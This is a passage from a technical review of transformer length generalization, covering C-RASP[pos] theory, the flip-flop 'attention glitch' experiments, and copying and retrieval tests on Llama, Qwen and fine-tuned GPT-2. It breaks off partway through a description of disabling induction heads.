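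The theory makes a similar distinction for retrieval. A program exists for returning the token after a query token that occurs once. If the query token occurs several times, a program still exists for returning the token after its first occurrence, because counting how often a token has appeared so far identifies the first. Whether an occurrence is the last depends on later tokens, which are not available at that position, and *Born a Transformer* reports that no program exists for returning the token after the last occurrence.

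These limits also affect models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the reasoning often has to repeat or look up earlier parts of itself. Kraus and colleagues proved that with a finite alphabet, written reasoning that C-RASP[pos] can generate solves only problems in TC⁰, a class of highly parallel computations that contains every problem transformers can solve without written reasoning. They name copying arbitrary strings and looking up the latest value as the two obstacles, and get around the first with unique signpost tokens.

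### What is proved and what rests on experiment

Researchers often shorten the theory to "transformers generalize exactly on the tasks that C-RASP[pos] can express". The evidence that transformers generalize on those tasks is quite different from the evidence that they fail to generalize on others.

| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| If a task has a C-RASP[pos] program, the idealized learner generalizes once the window is large enough | Proof, for absolute encodings |
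| The same holds for NoPE if the program uses no positional operations | Proof |
| If no local, periodic Limit Transformer performs the task, the learner's penalty grows without limit | Proof |
| If a task has no program, it has no such Limit Transformer either | Open in general, but proved for copying arbitrary strings |
| Transformers trained in the ordinary way fail on tasks without a program | Experiments |

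An unlimited penalty means that the learner needs more layers, more heads, larger weights or higher precision as the strings get longer. It then probably won't settle on one algorithm. Huang and colleagues proved that failure occurs infinitely often for some schedule of training lengths, but on that schedule the training length may grow far more slowly than the window. The result therefore doesn't prove that a transformer trained on 50 tokens must fail at 100. They leave open whether doubling the length could work for a task without a Limit Transformer.

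The theorem doesn't cover RoPE or ALiBi. Kraus and colleagues expect the same failures with these encodings, citing a result that C-RASP[pos] can express transformers that use them. That result limits what such models can do at every length, but it doesn't guarantee that they will generalize on the tasks that do have a program.

### Tests on transformers trained from scratch

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. They trained each model on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested it by exact match on lengths of 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. They used the 51 to 100 range to choose the model size and learning rate, so only the 101 to 150 range is an independent test. For nearly all tasks, they averaged five runs that had reached 100% accuracy within the training range, so the results measure generalization rather than whether the model could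 learn the task.

With absolute encodings, a two-layer model with one head per layer generalized on copying unique tokens, but a larger four-layer model did not generalize on copying strings of two symbols. Results on the other six tasks also matched the theory. The models generalized on tasks with a known program but not on parity or addition, which have none.

Alphabet size confounds the copying comparison, though, because a string of 150 different tokens needs at least 150 symbols, while the repeated version used only two. The proof also doesn't rule out success at these lengths. By the same birthday estimate as before, a program that matched the last 18 tokens would copy about 96% of random binary strings of 150 tokens. The small model evidently didn't learn such a program, perhaps because matching 18 tokens is much harder than matching one.

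The theory also predicted that unique copying would fail to generalize with NoPE, because the copying program has to look one place back, and Huang and colleagues proved that no program can copy without such a positional operation. Unique copying did fail to generalize in their experiments. This seems at odds with the results of Jelassi and colleagues, whose NoPE transformer lost accuracy only gradually on strings of random letters longer than 50 tokens. Their model had 12 layers instead of four, so it may have recovered position from the causal mask more accurately and therefore stayed accurate on longer inputs.

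The formal languages were regular languages, sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. At each position, the model had to predict which symbols could legally come next. Huang and colleagues found C-RASP[pos] programs for 13 of the 17 languages and proved that the other four have none. Models with absolute encodings generalized on all 13 and failed on the other four. Older measures of difficulty predicted these results much less accurately. For example, the models succeeded on a language with a dot-depth, one standard measure, of 12 and failed on one with a dot-depth of 2.

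For a new language, however, someone still had to find a C-RASP program or prove that none existed. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, developed an algorithm that decides whether a given regular language has one. They then trained transformers on a broad set of regular languages and found that the algorithm's results predicted length generalization better than any earlier classification.

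One of their comparisons uses two languages that look almost the same. Strings in the first consist of the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and strings in the second of ab and aabb. The transformers were trained on strings of up to 50 symbols, and their accuracy at lengths up to 150 differed sharply between the two languages.

A running total that goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b gives some idea of why. In the first language, each drop from 0 to −1 leads to exactly one drop to −2, so a legal string has equal numbers of the two. The illegal string bbabaa has one drop from 0 to −1 but two drops to −2, so comparing the counts reveals the error. In the second language, a rise from 0 to 1 may or may not lead to a rise to 2. The illegal string abaababb has two rises from 0 to 1 and two rises to 2, the same as the legal aabbaabb. These counts don't reveal the error because the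 initial ab adds a rise to 1 that offsets the extra rise to 2 later.

These results make the theory's predictions credible for small transformers on inputs two or three times the training length. They come from synthetic tasks and mostly from models with at most six layers, trained on a single task. *Born a Transformer* uses ten copying and retrieval tasks to test the predictions on pretrained models.

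### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem does not specify how long the training inputs must be, but in practice small differences in their length can matter a great deal. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite an addition experiment with models of up to 3 billion parameters. Models trained on 15-digit sums could not add 20-digit numbers, while models trained on 30 digits could generalize to 60. Extra data beyond a certain amount made little difference. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in models trained to count from one number to another. Training on up to 50 numbers gave near-perfect results at 100, and training on up to 60 was enough for 150.

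Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that no general method can calculate the necessary length from the size of the program. To tell two programs apart, a learner needs a string on which they differ. If someone could compute how long such a string might have to be, they could check all strings up to that length and decide whether any two programs are equivalent. In particular, they could decide whether a program accepts any string at all.

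That second question is as hard as deciding whether equations have whole-number solutions. A string can represent a solution by containing *x* copies of one letter, *y* of another and *z* of a third. To check that *x* + *y* = *z*, a program only has to compare counts. To check that *x* × *y* = *z*, it requires the third letter to appear in *y* blocks of *x* copies each, which it verifies by comparing running totals. For any set of equations, there is therefore a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string exactly when the equations have a solution. Matiyasevich's solution to Hilbert's tenth problem showed that no algorithm can decide whether a solution exists for all equations, so no algorithm can compute the training length either.

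Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why generalization in experiments is always partial. A model might generalize from 40 tokens to 500, for example, and then degrade. This may be part of the reason, but Zhou and colleagues gave the simpler explanation that training is noisy and finite precision makes a learned program only approximately right.

Simpler programs do have computable bounds. With one layer of counting, the necessary training length is polynomial in the largest constant in the program. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues also studied C-RASP₊, a version that can count only up to fixed thresholds and matches transformers that round every number, even inside attention. Its bound is exponential, and no better bound is possible in the worst case. For example, the program "accept if there are at least $2^{20}$ a's" is short, because the threshold takes only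 21 binary digits, but it differs from a program that rejects everything only on strings with more than a million a's.

Henry and colleagues used a different method to derive a bound for fixed-precision transformers. They built a machine that reads a string and tracks whether the learned transformer still agrees with the correct one. A transformer can add to its stored keys and values but never remove any, so this machine never returns to a state it has left. If the two transformers disagree on any string, they must disagree on one no longer than the machine's longest chain of states.

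One of their two formulas for the bound gives more than $10^{300}$ for heads with 64 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, although the other can give a far smaller value when the alphabet is small. Their prediction that a few long examples can beat many short ones is more useful than the bound. It held up in experiments that kept the number of training tokens fixed and tested on strings five times the training length.

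### Bounds from compressed strings

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a mismatch between theory and experiment. Parity has no C-RASP program, but parity for strings with at most *k* ones does, because a program can list the allowed counts (zero, two, four and so on). The theory therefore predicts that transformers will generalize on this limited task, but in experiments they fail even when *k* is only about 50.

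Their answer depends on program size. They considered C-RASP₊ and programs with a single layer of counting. They measured strings by a compressed description, in which a thousand a's followed by a b becomes "a × 1,000, b". They proved that any two different programs give different outputs on some string whose compressed description is at most polynomially longer than the programs. There are exponentially many descriptions of up to that length, so a training set of exponential size is enough, whereas the earlier bound was doubly exponential (an exponential of an exponential).

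| Task | Size of the program | Training examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| More than *k* a's | About log *k* | Polynomial in *k* |
| More than *k* a's, and more a's than b's | About log *k* | Polynomial in *k* |
| An even number of a's, up to 2*k* | About *k* | Exponential in *k* |

In Zetzsche and colleagues' experiments, transformers generalized almost perfectly on the first task but failed on limited parity at moderate values of *k*. The match with the theory is encouraging, but the bounds show only how many examples are enough, so they don't prove that limited parity needs exponentially many. The proof also uses an unusual training set, which contains every string with a short description, including some that are exponentially long.

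A similar puzzle arises in copying. There are finitely many strings of at most *N* tokens, so some program copies them all, including those with repeats. But that program must grow with *N*. For Alice's messages to distinguish all binary strings of length *N*, the constant $C$ must be at least $N/\log_2 N$, which is about 100 for 1,000 tokens and about 50,000 for a million.

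## Recalling the latest value: the flip-flop experiments

Experiments had shown that transformers struggle to return the most recent of several values before theorists proved that the task has no C-RASP[pos] program. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, trained thousands of small transformers to remember a single bit. Nearly all were perfect on ordinary test strings, but most made occasional mistakes on unusual strings of the same length, whereas a much smaller recurrent network made none.

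### The flip-flop language

A flip-flop is an electronic circuit that stores one bit. In the flip-flop language, a string is a series of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" (w) stores its bit. "Ignore" (i) comes with a random bit that has no effect. After "read" (r), the model has to supply the stored bit. Every string starts with a write and ends with a read.

| Instruction and bit | w 1 | i 0 | r 1 | w 0 | i 1 | i 1 | r ? |
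|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer is 0, because the last write stored a 0. An induction head would get this wrong by matching the final r to the earlier r and copying the 1 that came after it. A head that attends equally to the writes would do no better, since it would return an even blend of 1 and 0. The model has to find the writes by content and then pick the last one by position.

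The same operation is needed to track a variable that a program reassigns or a fact that changes during a story. It also matters in theory because a fixed arrangement of flip-flops can simulate a large class of finite-state machines.

### A two-layer solution for a fixed length

Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with two layers and one head per layer can solve the task for strings of any fixed length $T$. The first layer marks each write and the bit after it. The second layer then gives position $j$ the score

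$$s_j=c\left(m_j+\frac{j}{T}\right)$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 for marked tokens and 0 for the rest, and $c$ is a scale set by the weights. The position term varies by less than 1 across the string, so every marked token scores higher than every unmarked one. The latest marked token scores highest, and it is the bit the model needs.

Its lead is small, however, because the scores of neighbouring positions differ by only $c/T$. For a lead of 5 in a string of 512 symbols, $c$ has to be 2,560, and a string ten times as long needs a $c$ ten times as large. This solution therefore uses different weights for different lengths, and a local, periodic Limit Transformer has no such position term.

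### Training and test strings

The training strings had 512 symbols, or 256 instructions. Liu and colleagues fixed the first and last instructions and drew the others at random. They also tested the models on "sparse" strings, which consist almost entirely of ignores, and on "dense" strings, which have few.

| Test set | Ignore | Write | Read | Average writes per string | Reads tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
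| Ordinary (same mix as training) | 80% | 10% | 10% | 26 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 98% | 1% | 1% | 3.5 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 45% | 45% | 115 | 345,781 |

They tried 64 model shapes, with two to eight layers and up to 101 million parameters. Most of the detailed work used a six-layer model with 19 million parameters, which they trained on 160,000 strings, repeating the training with 500 random seeds. In all, they trained more than 10,000 transformers.

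Apart from a few runs that did not converge, the models made no errors on ordinary strings. On sparse and dense strings, most answers were still right, but error rates varied widely between seeds, and even between checkpoints of the same run. Liu and colleagues named these sporadic errors "attention glitches".

The recurrent network, a one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters, trained on a twentieth as many strings and was perfect in all 100 runs. The memory limit that hampers recurrent networks in copying doesn't matter here, because they only have to store one bit. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) reports that Mamba-2, a newer fixed-state model, reached 96.25% accuracy on unfamiliar strings with one layer and 99.05% with two.

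### How a perfect score can hide the errors

Because of the training distribution, a model can score 100% and still be unreliable. Earlier reads repeat the stored bit, so a model can copy it from either the previous read or the latest write. The difficult reads come after a long run of ignores.

In the training distribution, only about one read in 86,000 comes after 50 or more ignores in a row, compared with about 31% in the sparse test set. A baseline model's training data contains roughly 50 such reads out of 4.2 million, so they have little effect on the model's average loss. The ordinary test set probably contains none, so a model that always fails on such reads could still get a perfect score on it.

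Dense strings, by contrast, are unfamiliar because they have more than four times as many writes as training strings, so the model has to pick the last write from many more candidates.

### Diluted attention or the wrong write?

Liu and colleagues first considered whether the models might be using only a short window of recent tokens. A model like that would make errors after long gaps, but it could only guess in those cases, and the transformers were mostly right. A short window also wouldn't explain the errors on dense strings. They proposed two other causes.

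One possible cause of the errors is attention dilution, which later work on retrieval from long contexts develops further. Every string in these tests has 512 symbols, so length alone can't be the cause. Liu and colleagues also note that spreading attention over ignored tokens does no harm if their value vectors contribute nothing to the answer. Dilution would then depend on the number of writes, which makes it a more plausible cause of errors on dense strings than on sparse ones.

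The other is the difficulty of preferring the most recent write. Liu and colleagues analysed a one-layer model whose positional encoding is the position divided by a constant. Its attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ includes a term $a\,i\,j$, where $a$ depends on the learned weights. This term can grow with the square of the string's length, while the other terms grow at most linearly.

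If $a$ is positive, the term adds more to the scores of later tokens, so in a long enough string a recent ignore outscores a lone write at the start. If $a$ is negative, old writes eventually outscore the latest one. Perfect accuracy at every length therefore requires $a$ to be exactly zero, which training is unlikely to achieve.

Liu and colleagues observed this attention failure in a one-layer model. They trained the model on strings of 500 symbols, then gave it a string of more than 800 with only two writes. At early positions, the model attended to the correct write. At later positions its attention drifted, and by the end almost all of it was on recent tokens that contained no information about the answer.

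The C-RASP[pos] results are in line with this earlier explanation. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP[pos] program can decide whether a string's last symbol, ignoring a filler symbol at the end, is a b. They describe this task as a simple model of the flip-flop, and its language is one of the four regular languages on which their transformers failed to generalize to longer strings. Their framework assumes away dilution, so the limit holds even when attention can stay sharp.

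### Sharper attention and more varied data

To counter dilution, Liu and colleagues added attention-sharpening regularizers, terms in the training loss that penalize spread-out attention. One penalizes the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when many tokens share the weight. Sharpening cut errors by about a factor of ten but did not eliminate them.

Some of the sharpened heads put nearly all their weight on the wrong write, often an early one. Dilution can't produce that kind of error, so these cases favour the second explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the causal mask may bias attention toward early writes, because more positions can attend to them during training.

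Other changes had mixed effects:

- Randomly dropping half of the embedding values during training reduced errors on sparse strings by about a factor of 100.
- Fixed positional encodings helped on dense strings but had no clear benefit on sparse ones.
- More training data of the same kind helped on sparse strings but made dense ones worse.
- Larger models were not consistently more reliable.

Training on a mixture that included sparse and dense strings worked far better than any of these. In six of 25 runs, the model made no errors in more than 700,000 test reads. Ordinary training can therefore produce weights that handle all three kinds of string at 512 symbols, so the architecture did not prevent success at that length. Because the test strings were as long as the training strings, these experiments provide little evidence about length generalization in the strict sense. They mainly test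 generalization to longer gaps and more competing writes.

### Replications with redesigned attention

Later experiments reproduced the failures and found that they depend heavily on the positional encoding. Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, trained four-layer models on 512-symbol strings. Every design they tried scored 100% on ordinary strings. These are average accuracies over four seeds for some of the designs on the other two sets:

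| Attention design | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| No positional encoding (NoPE) | 99.97% | 0.15% |
| Learned absolute encoding | 90.6% | 27.4% |
| RoPE | 72.8% | 100% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 93.4% | 100% |
| Threshold Relative Attention (TRA) | 100% | 100% |

A model without an explicit positional encoding (NoPE) handles long gaps but has trouble telling which of many writes came last. With RoPE, the model identifies the latest write when the writes are nearby but is less reliable over long distances.

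Opper and colleagues' TRA design deals with both problems. It first removes every token whose content score falls below a threshold, then measures distance by counting only the remaining tokens, and favours the nearest. If only writes pass the threshold, the latest write is always the nearest candidate, however many ignores come after it. TRA also did well at copying strings with repeated tokens. After training on strings of up to 50 tokens from a ten-symbol alphabet, it copied 98% of strings of 200 to 300 tokens perfectly, whereas RoPE and NoPE models copied none perfectly.

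The Forgetting Transformer instead gives each token a learned gate that can reduce the attention weight of everything before it, so a write can in principle erase all earlier writes. Its results vary between studies. In a test of one-layer models, *PaTH Attention* (2025) reports errors on 36.3% of reads in sparse strings for the Forgetting Transformer and 40.3% for RoPE. In *First Passage Attention*, Yuxuan Liu (2026) trained one-layer models on 256-symbol strings and counted a run as successful if its error was at most 1%. The Forgetting Transformer combined with RoPE succeeded in all 15 runs, while ordinary attention with RoPE succeeded in none.

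One-layer tests exaggerate the weakness of ordinary attention, since the construction by Liu and colleagues needs two layers. *PaTH Attention* tested one-layer models, and the one using RoPE got 6.9% of reads wrong even on ordinary strings. PaTH, the design proposed in that paper, reduced the error rate on sparse strings to 0.0001%, also with one layer. It compares a query and a key through a series of transformations, one for each token between them, so those tokens can change how well the query and key match.

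A much simpler change may also be enough. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), models with ALiBi, which favours recent tokens, solved both sparse and dense strings almost perfectly. RoPE models generalized poorly at eight times the training length. That experiment tests length generalization itself, and the RoPE result is consistent with the C-RASP[pos] prediction.

### The latest value in language models

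Liu and colleagues also tested language models available in 2023, the largest being GPT-NeoX with 20 billion parameters. They turned the task into a story in which Alice switches a light on or off while Bob eats fruit, and asked for the state of the light. Larger models did better, but every model's accuracy fell as the story got longer. In an informal test, ChatGPT with GPT-4 understood the rules of the flip-flop language and could answer correctly on strings of up to 400 symbols, but it failed on a string of 1,000.

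They suggested that attention glitches might cause some of the errors in which a language model contradicts its input. They did not test this, and prompting alone can't distinguish a glitch from a misunderstanding of the task.

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025), a larger study, tested later models on a task closer to reading a real log. The models received a stream of updates to 46 named items, with 3 to 400 values for each, and had to give the latest value of every item. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates, and most wrong answers were older values of the same item. The largest models still had fairly high accuracy at 400 updates, but almost all mid-sized models fell to zero. Telling the models to disregard earlier values barely helped.

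Wang and Sun found the same decline when they held the input length constant and varied only the number of competing values, so length can't be the whole explanation. The wrong answers are consistent with a failure to pick the latest write, but dilution among many similar values could also produce them.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that earlier values disrupted recall of later ones more than the reverse in all 39 models tested. This matches the theory's distinction between first and last occurrences. Users would have trouble noticing these errors because more than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty.

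## Ten copying and retrieval tasks in pretrained models

Pretrained language models are far larger than the transformers in most of the experiments so far, and they learn from billions of words of varied text instead of one task. Either difference might remove the limits seen in small models. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* tests this possibility most directly. Veitsman and colleagues determined which of ten copying and retrieval tasks have a C-RASP[pos] program, then tested pretrained models on all ten.

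With prompting alone, the results matched the theory poorly. Large models copied short strings with repeated tokens almost perfectly, although that task has no program, and did badly on some retrieval tasks that do have one. But after fine-tuning, a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters generalized to longer inputs on exactly the six tasks with a program.

### The ten tasks

The string C A B D A E can illustrate all six retrieval tasks, because D occurs once and A twice. It can also illustrate copying with repeated tokens. Changing the second A to F makes every token unique.

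| Task | String | Query | Correct output | C-RASP[pos] program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the only occurrence | C A B D A E | D | A | Yes |
| Left of the only occurrence | C A B D A E | D | B | Yes |
| Right of the first occurrence | C A B D A E | A | B | Yes |
| Left of the first occurrence | C A B D A E | A | C | Yes |
| Right of the last occurrence | C A B D A E | A | E | No |
| Left of the last occurrence | C A B D A E | A | D | No |
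| Copy unique tokens forward | C A B D F E | None | C A B D F E | Yes |
| Copy unique tokens in reverse | C A B D F E | None | E F D B A C | Yes |
| Copy repeated tokens forward | C A B D A E | None | C A B D A E | No |
| Copy repeated tokens in reverse | C A B D A E | None | E A D B A C | No |

Returning the token to the right of the query's last occurrence is another form of the flip-flop task, where the query is "write" and the answer is the bit after the last "write".

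### Why the first occurrence has a program and the last does not

The program for retrieving the neighbour of a unique token is nearly the same as the one for copying unique tokens. It records every pair of neighbouring tokens, then looks for the pair that contains the query. If the query token occurs several times, several pairs contain it, and the program needs a way to choose between them.

To choose the first, it marks each position where the running count of the token is one and records only the pairs that begin with a marked token:

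```
is_first[a](i)    = token(i) = a
                    and (number of j <= i with token(j) = a) <= 1

after_first[a](i) = (number of j with j = i-1 and is_first[a](j)) >= 1

pair_seen[a,b](i) = (number of j <= i with token(j) = b
                     and after_first[a](j)) >= 1

next_is[b](i)     = for some a: token(i) = a and pair_seen[a,b](i)
```

In C A B D A E, the query A begins two pairs, A B and A E. Only the first A has a mark, so the program returns B. To return the token on the left, the program has to record pairs whose second token has a mark. C A qualifies and D A does not, so the answer is C. (The preprint's program for the left version tests the wrong token of the pair and would accept both, but the correction is simple.)

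A running count can't mark the last occurrence in the same way. To rule out other methods, Veitsman and colleagues argue by contradiction, supposing that some program could return the token after the last occurrence of any query.

The program could then take strings in which every w precedes a 0 or a 1, with any number of filler symbols in between. Given the query w, it would return the latest bit. If a single symbol, a or b, replaces each w and its bit, the program in effect tests whether the latest non-filler symbol is an a or a b.

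With such a test, a program could easily detect two b's with only filler between them. It would look for a b at a position where the test gave b one place back. Looking one place back is a local count and searching over positions is an ordinary count, so the whole program would be in C-RASP[pos]. But Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP[pos] program can detect this pattern, so the program for the last occurrence can't exist either. The same argument applies to the token on the left.

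The impossibility proof for forward copying applies almost unchanged to copying repeated tokens in reverse, because Bob still needs enough information from Alice to reproduce her whole string, whichever end he starts from.

### Induction and anti-induction heads

The theory therefore predicts that repetition matters but direction doesn't. A program that has recorded pairs of neighbouring tokens can use them to look up either token from the other.

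Attention heads have the same symmetry. Forward and reverse copying use the same previous-token head, and the head after it differs only in what it searches and what it copies:

| Head | Compares the query token with | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | The stored predecessor | The token itself |
| Anti-induction | The token itself | The stored predecessor |

Given the string C A B D F E and the query D, an induction head finds position 5, which stores D as its predecessor, and copies the F there. An anti-induction head finds position 4, which holds D, and copies B, the predecessor stored there. The two circuits need the same number of layers and heads, so neither should be harder to represent.

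Veitsman and colleagues checked the predictions on small transformers that they trained from scratch on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. With absolute positional encodings, the results matched the predictions on all ten tasks. With RoPE, the only exception was that models trained directly on copying unique tokens did not generalize perfectly in either direction.

RoPE models trained on unique retrieval did generalize. Running one of them repeatedly, with each output as the next query, copied whole strings correctly. Weights that copy longer strings therefore exist for RoPE, but training on the copying task did not produce them. The researchers did not determine whether this reflects a deeper difference between the encodings or only a difficulty in training. The question matters for larger models because most of them use RoPE.

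### Prompting Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

The large models were Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5, with 7 and 32 billion. Veitsman and colleagues tested each as a base model, which only continues a text, and in a version trained further to follow instructions. They used 1,500 strings at each length from 10 to 50 tokens, in steps of ten, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The strings were letters and digits separated by spaces, so that each character was one token. The researchers stopped at 50 tokens because a string of unique tokens needs a different character at every position.

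Each prompt included a few solved examples. For retrieval, the researchers tried 20 kinds of prompt, which varied the separator, the length of the examples and the instructions. Some prompts had no instructions, and others gave a mathematical definition with a worked explanation. The four tasks with a repeated query used the same strings but had different correct answers. The same was true of the two tasks with a unique query, so the strings can't explain differences within either group.

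Every model was better at returning the token on the right than the one on the left, and better at copying forward than in reverse, at all lengths and with all prompts. The gap also appeared when the prompt contained only examples, so unfamiliarity with words such as "left" and "reverse" can't be the reason. Larger models and instruction-tuned models did better on the leftward and reverse tasks, but a clear gap remained.

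Forward copying was nearly perfect at every length, whether or not tokens repeated, even though no C-RASP[pos] program exists for copying repeated tokens. This is less of a problem for the theory than it seems. Copying 50 tokens is almost certainly within the training range of these models, and strings this short contain few long repeats. If the characters were uniformly random over 62 letters and digits, a 50-token string would have these repeats on average:

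| Repeated item | Expected number of matching pairs |
|---|---|
| One character | 20 |
| Two characters in a row | 0.3 |
| Three characters in a row | 0.005 |

A model that matched the last three tokens would copy about 99.5% of such strings correctly, so for that model, repeated copying at this length is hardly different from unique copying.

The poor results on retrieving the token next to a first occurrence were more surprising, since small transformers learn this task and generalize on it. The prompts seem to be part of the explanation, because retrieval accuracy varied widely from prompt to prompt, while copying accuracy hardly varied. In most retrieval tasks, prompts without instructions gave the worst results, and the mathematical definition with an explanation gave the best. Some of the errors probably occurred because the models didn't work out which occurrence the examples referred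 to, and a person shown five examples without a rule might have the same trouble.

### Errors in 500 tokens of Lorem Ipsum

Short strings produced almost no errors in forward copying, so Veitsman and colleagues built a harder test from Lorem Ipsum, a pseudo-Latin filler text. They shuffled the words within sentences, doubled some words and repeated some sentences up to four times. Each paragraph had about 500 tokens but only a little over 70 distinct ones, so each occurred about seven times on average.

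The researchers looked at where errors began in outputs whose length was reasonably close to the source's, rather than measuring how many copies were perfect. They used an alignment algorithm originally for comparing protein sequences to match each copy with its source and identify insertions, deletions and substitutions. They then examined the last correct token before each error. They called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it in different places in the paragraph.

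In all the models, nearly every error began just after an ambiguous token. In one example, the source had a full stop after "tempora magnam", but earlier in the paragraph "velit" had followed "magnam". The model wrote "velit neque" instead of the full stop, repeated the last few words and then finished. An induction head that attended to the earlier "magnam" would make this kind of error.

How much this pattern means depends on how common ambiguous tokens are. For Llama, an average paragraph had 32 distinct tokens that were ambiguous and 40 that were not, so about 45% were ambiguous. The share for Qwen was almost the same. But these figures count each token once, however often it occurs, while an error can begin at any of the 500 positions.

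The share of positions with an ambiguous token is probably higher, although Veitsman and colleagues do not report it. A token must occur at least twice to be ambiguous, and a common token has more chances to be followed by different tokens. Ambiguous tokens would fill at most 92% of the positions, if each of the 40 unambiguous tokens occurred only once. The true figure may well be much lower, because the first piece of a word can occur many times and always have the same successor when the tokenizer splits the word in two.

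Even so, the link between ambiguity and errors probably holds. Suppose 99% of errors began after ambiguous tokens. If those tokens filled 45% of positions, an error would be about 120 times as likely after an ambiguous token as after an unambiguous one. If they filled 92%, it would still be about nine times as likely.

The cause of the link is less certain. Unambiguous tokens are easy to continue by almost any method, including knowing how a word is spelled. The errors are consistent with matching by content, but they don't show how many tokens the models matched or why they did not use position. Matching more tokens would resolve many of the ambiguities, but not those where a whole sentence recurs with a different continuation.

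Veitsman and colleagues also used the same prompts to have models copy 500-token passages from research papers, and even the smallest models made no mistakes. The papers dated from April 2025, so the models are unlikely to have memorized them. Length alone therefore can't explain the errors on Lorem Ipsum.

The two kinds of text also differ in that only the research papers make sense. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that language models have induction heads that copy whole words by their meaning, alongside those that copy token by token. When they removed the token-level heads from Llama-2-7b, it could no longer copy nonsense. The heads that copy by meaning may therefore help a model copy a research paper but not shuffled pseudo-Latin. A better comparison would be shuffled pseudo-Latin of the same length with a larger vocabulary and no repeated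 sentences.

### Reversing a git log

A second test with more realistic inputs used the history of changes, or commits, that programmers keep with the software git. A git log lists the newest commit first. Programmers need that order to undo a series of commits, but they need the oldest first to apply the commits to another version of the program.

Veitsman and colleagues generated logs of 10 to 25 commits, each with a random seven-character code and a short message, and asked models to repeat the list in its original order or in reverse. The Llama models reproduced the original order almost perfectly but were less accurate in reverse. Qwen scored no more than 10% in early trials, even with only five commits, so the researchers excluded it, and the result comes from only one family of models.

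It is also better evidence about pretraining than about architecture. As Veitsman and colleagues point out, reversing the order of words can be as hard as reversing single tokens, since every word might be a single token. Their commit logs are an easier case, though, because the codes rarely repeat. With 268 million possible codes, the chance that any two commits in a log of 25 share one is about one in a million.

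A program could therefore use the code of the commit it has just written to find that commit, then move to the one before it. All the lines are short, so the distance between neighbouring commits has a fixed limit, which C-RASP[pos] can handle. In theoretical terms, the task seems closer to reversing unique tokens, which transformers can learn to do at greater lengths.

The instruction-tuned models often wrote code to solve the copying and retrieval tasks until the researchers told them not to. A programming assistant that can run its own code could avoid most errors on these tasks. Veitsman and colleagues suggest using such tools for long strings where a single mistake matters, like cryptographic keys and DNA sequences.

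### Fine-tuning GPT-2 on each task

Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on each of the ten tasks separately to distinguish abilities that models lack from abilities that prompts fail to bring out. Training inputs had up to 100 tokens, with one token per character, and test inputs had 101 to 200. For copying, these lengths include both the source string and its copy, so the source strings had at most about 50 tokens in training and 100 in the tests.

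Because GPT-2 uses absolute position encodings, the researchers shifted each training input by a random number of positions, so that the model also trained on the positions it would need for the longer tests. They made the longer retrieval tests harder by placing every occurrence of the query token in the first half of the string. The model then had to look back over at least half the string to find the answer. They reported only runs in which the training loss reached zero, so the results exclude models that hadn't learned the task.

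| Task | C-RASP[pos] program | Prompted Llama and Qwen, up to 50 tokens | Fine-tuned GPT-2, 101 to 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve next to the only occurrence | Yes | Fairly good on the right, worse on the left | Perfect |
| Retrieve next to the first occurrence | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Retrieve next to the last occurrence | No | Poor | Accuracy dropped |
| Copy unique tokens | Yes | Nearly perfect forward, worse in reverse | Perfect |
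| Copy repeated tokens | No | Nearly perfect forward, worse in reverse | Accuracy dropped |

The results agreed with the theory on all ten tasks, and the difference between left and right largely disappeared. Prompting had underestimated the model on some tasks and overestimated it on others. The model could learn to retrieve what was next to a first occurrence, at lengths beyond its training examples, and its nearly perfect copying of short repeated strings did not show that copying would generalize.

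The first-occurrence and last-occurrence retrieval tasks provide the cleanest comparison. They used the same kinds of string and query, the same training lengths and the same restriction to the first half of the string, and differed only in which occurrence counted. The model generalized on one task but not the other, which is hard to explain by length, alphabet or attention dilution alone.

The comparison is less controlled for copying because, in the examples that Veitsman and colleagues give, the repeated strings contain only digits, while the unique strings mix letters and digits. The proof also doesn't imply failure at these lengths. A model that matched the last five digits would copy about 95% of random 100-digit strings correctly, and this method can be written as a C-RASP[pos] program. GPT-2 evidently learned a method that worked less well on longer strings. It may have matched fewer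 digits or relied on positions in a way that only suited the training lengths.

GPT-2's context window is 1,024 tokens, so none of the test inputs was long compared with its pretraining texts. Even so, the model did not generalize repeated copying from short examples to longer inputs. This is good evidence that pretraining on long texts isn't enough to produce length generalization on this task, at least for a model of this size.

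### Removing the heads

To explain the difference between left and right, Veitsman and colleagues compared the induction and anti-induction heads in the original and fine-tuned models. They measured the attention from each token in the copy to the same token in the source (the anti-induction pattern) and to the token after it (the induction pattern). Fine-tuning on forward copying strengthened the induction heads, and fine-tuning on reverse copying strengthened the anti-induction heads.

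Attention weights alone don't prove that a head affects the output, so the researchers also disabled each kind of circuit. They did this in two runs of the model:

1. In the first run, they blocked the information that each source token normally receives from its predecessor, and saved the resulting keys and values.
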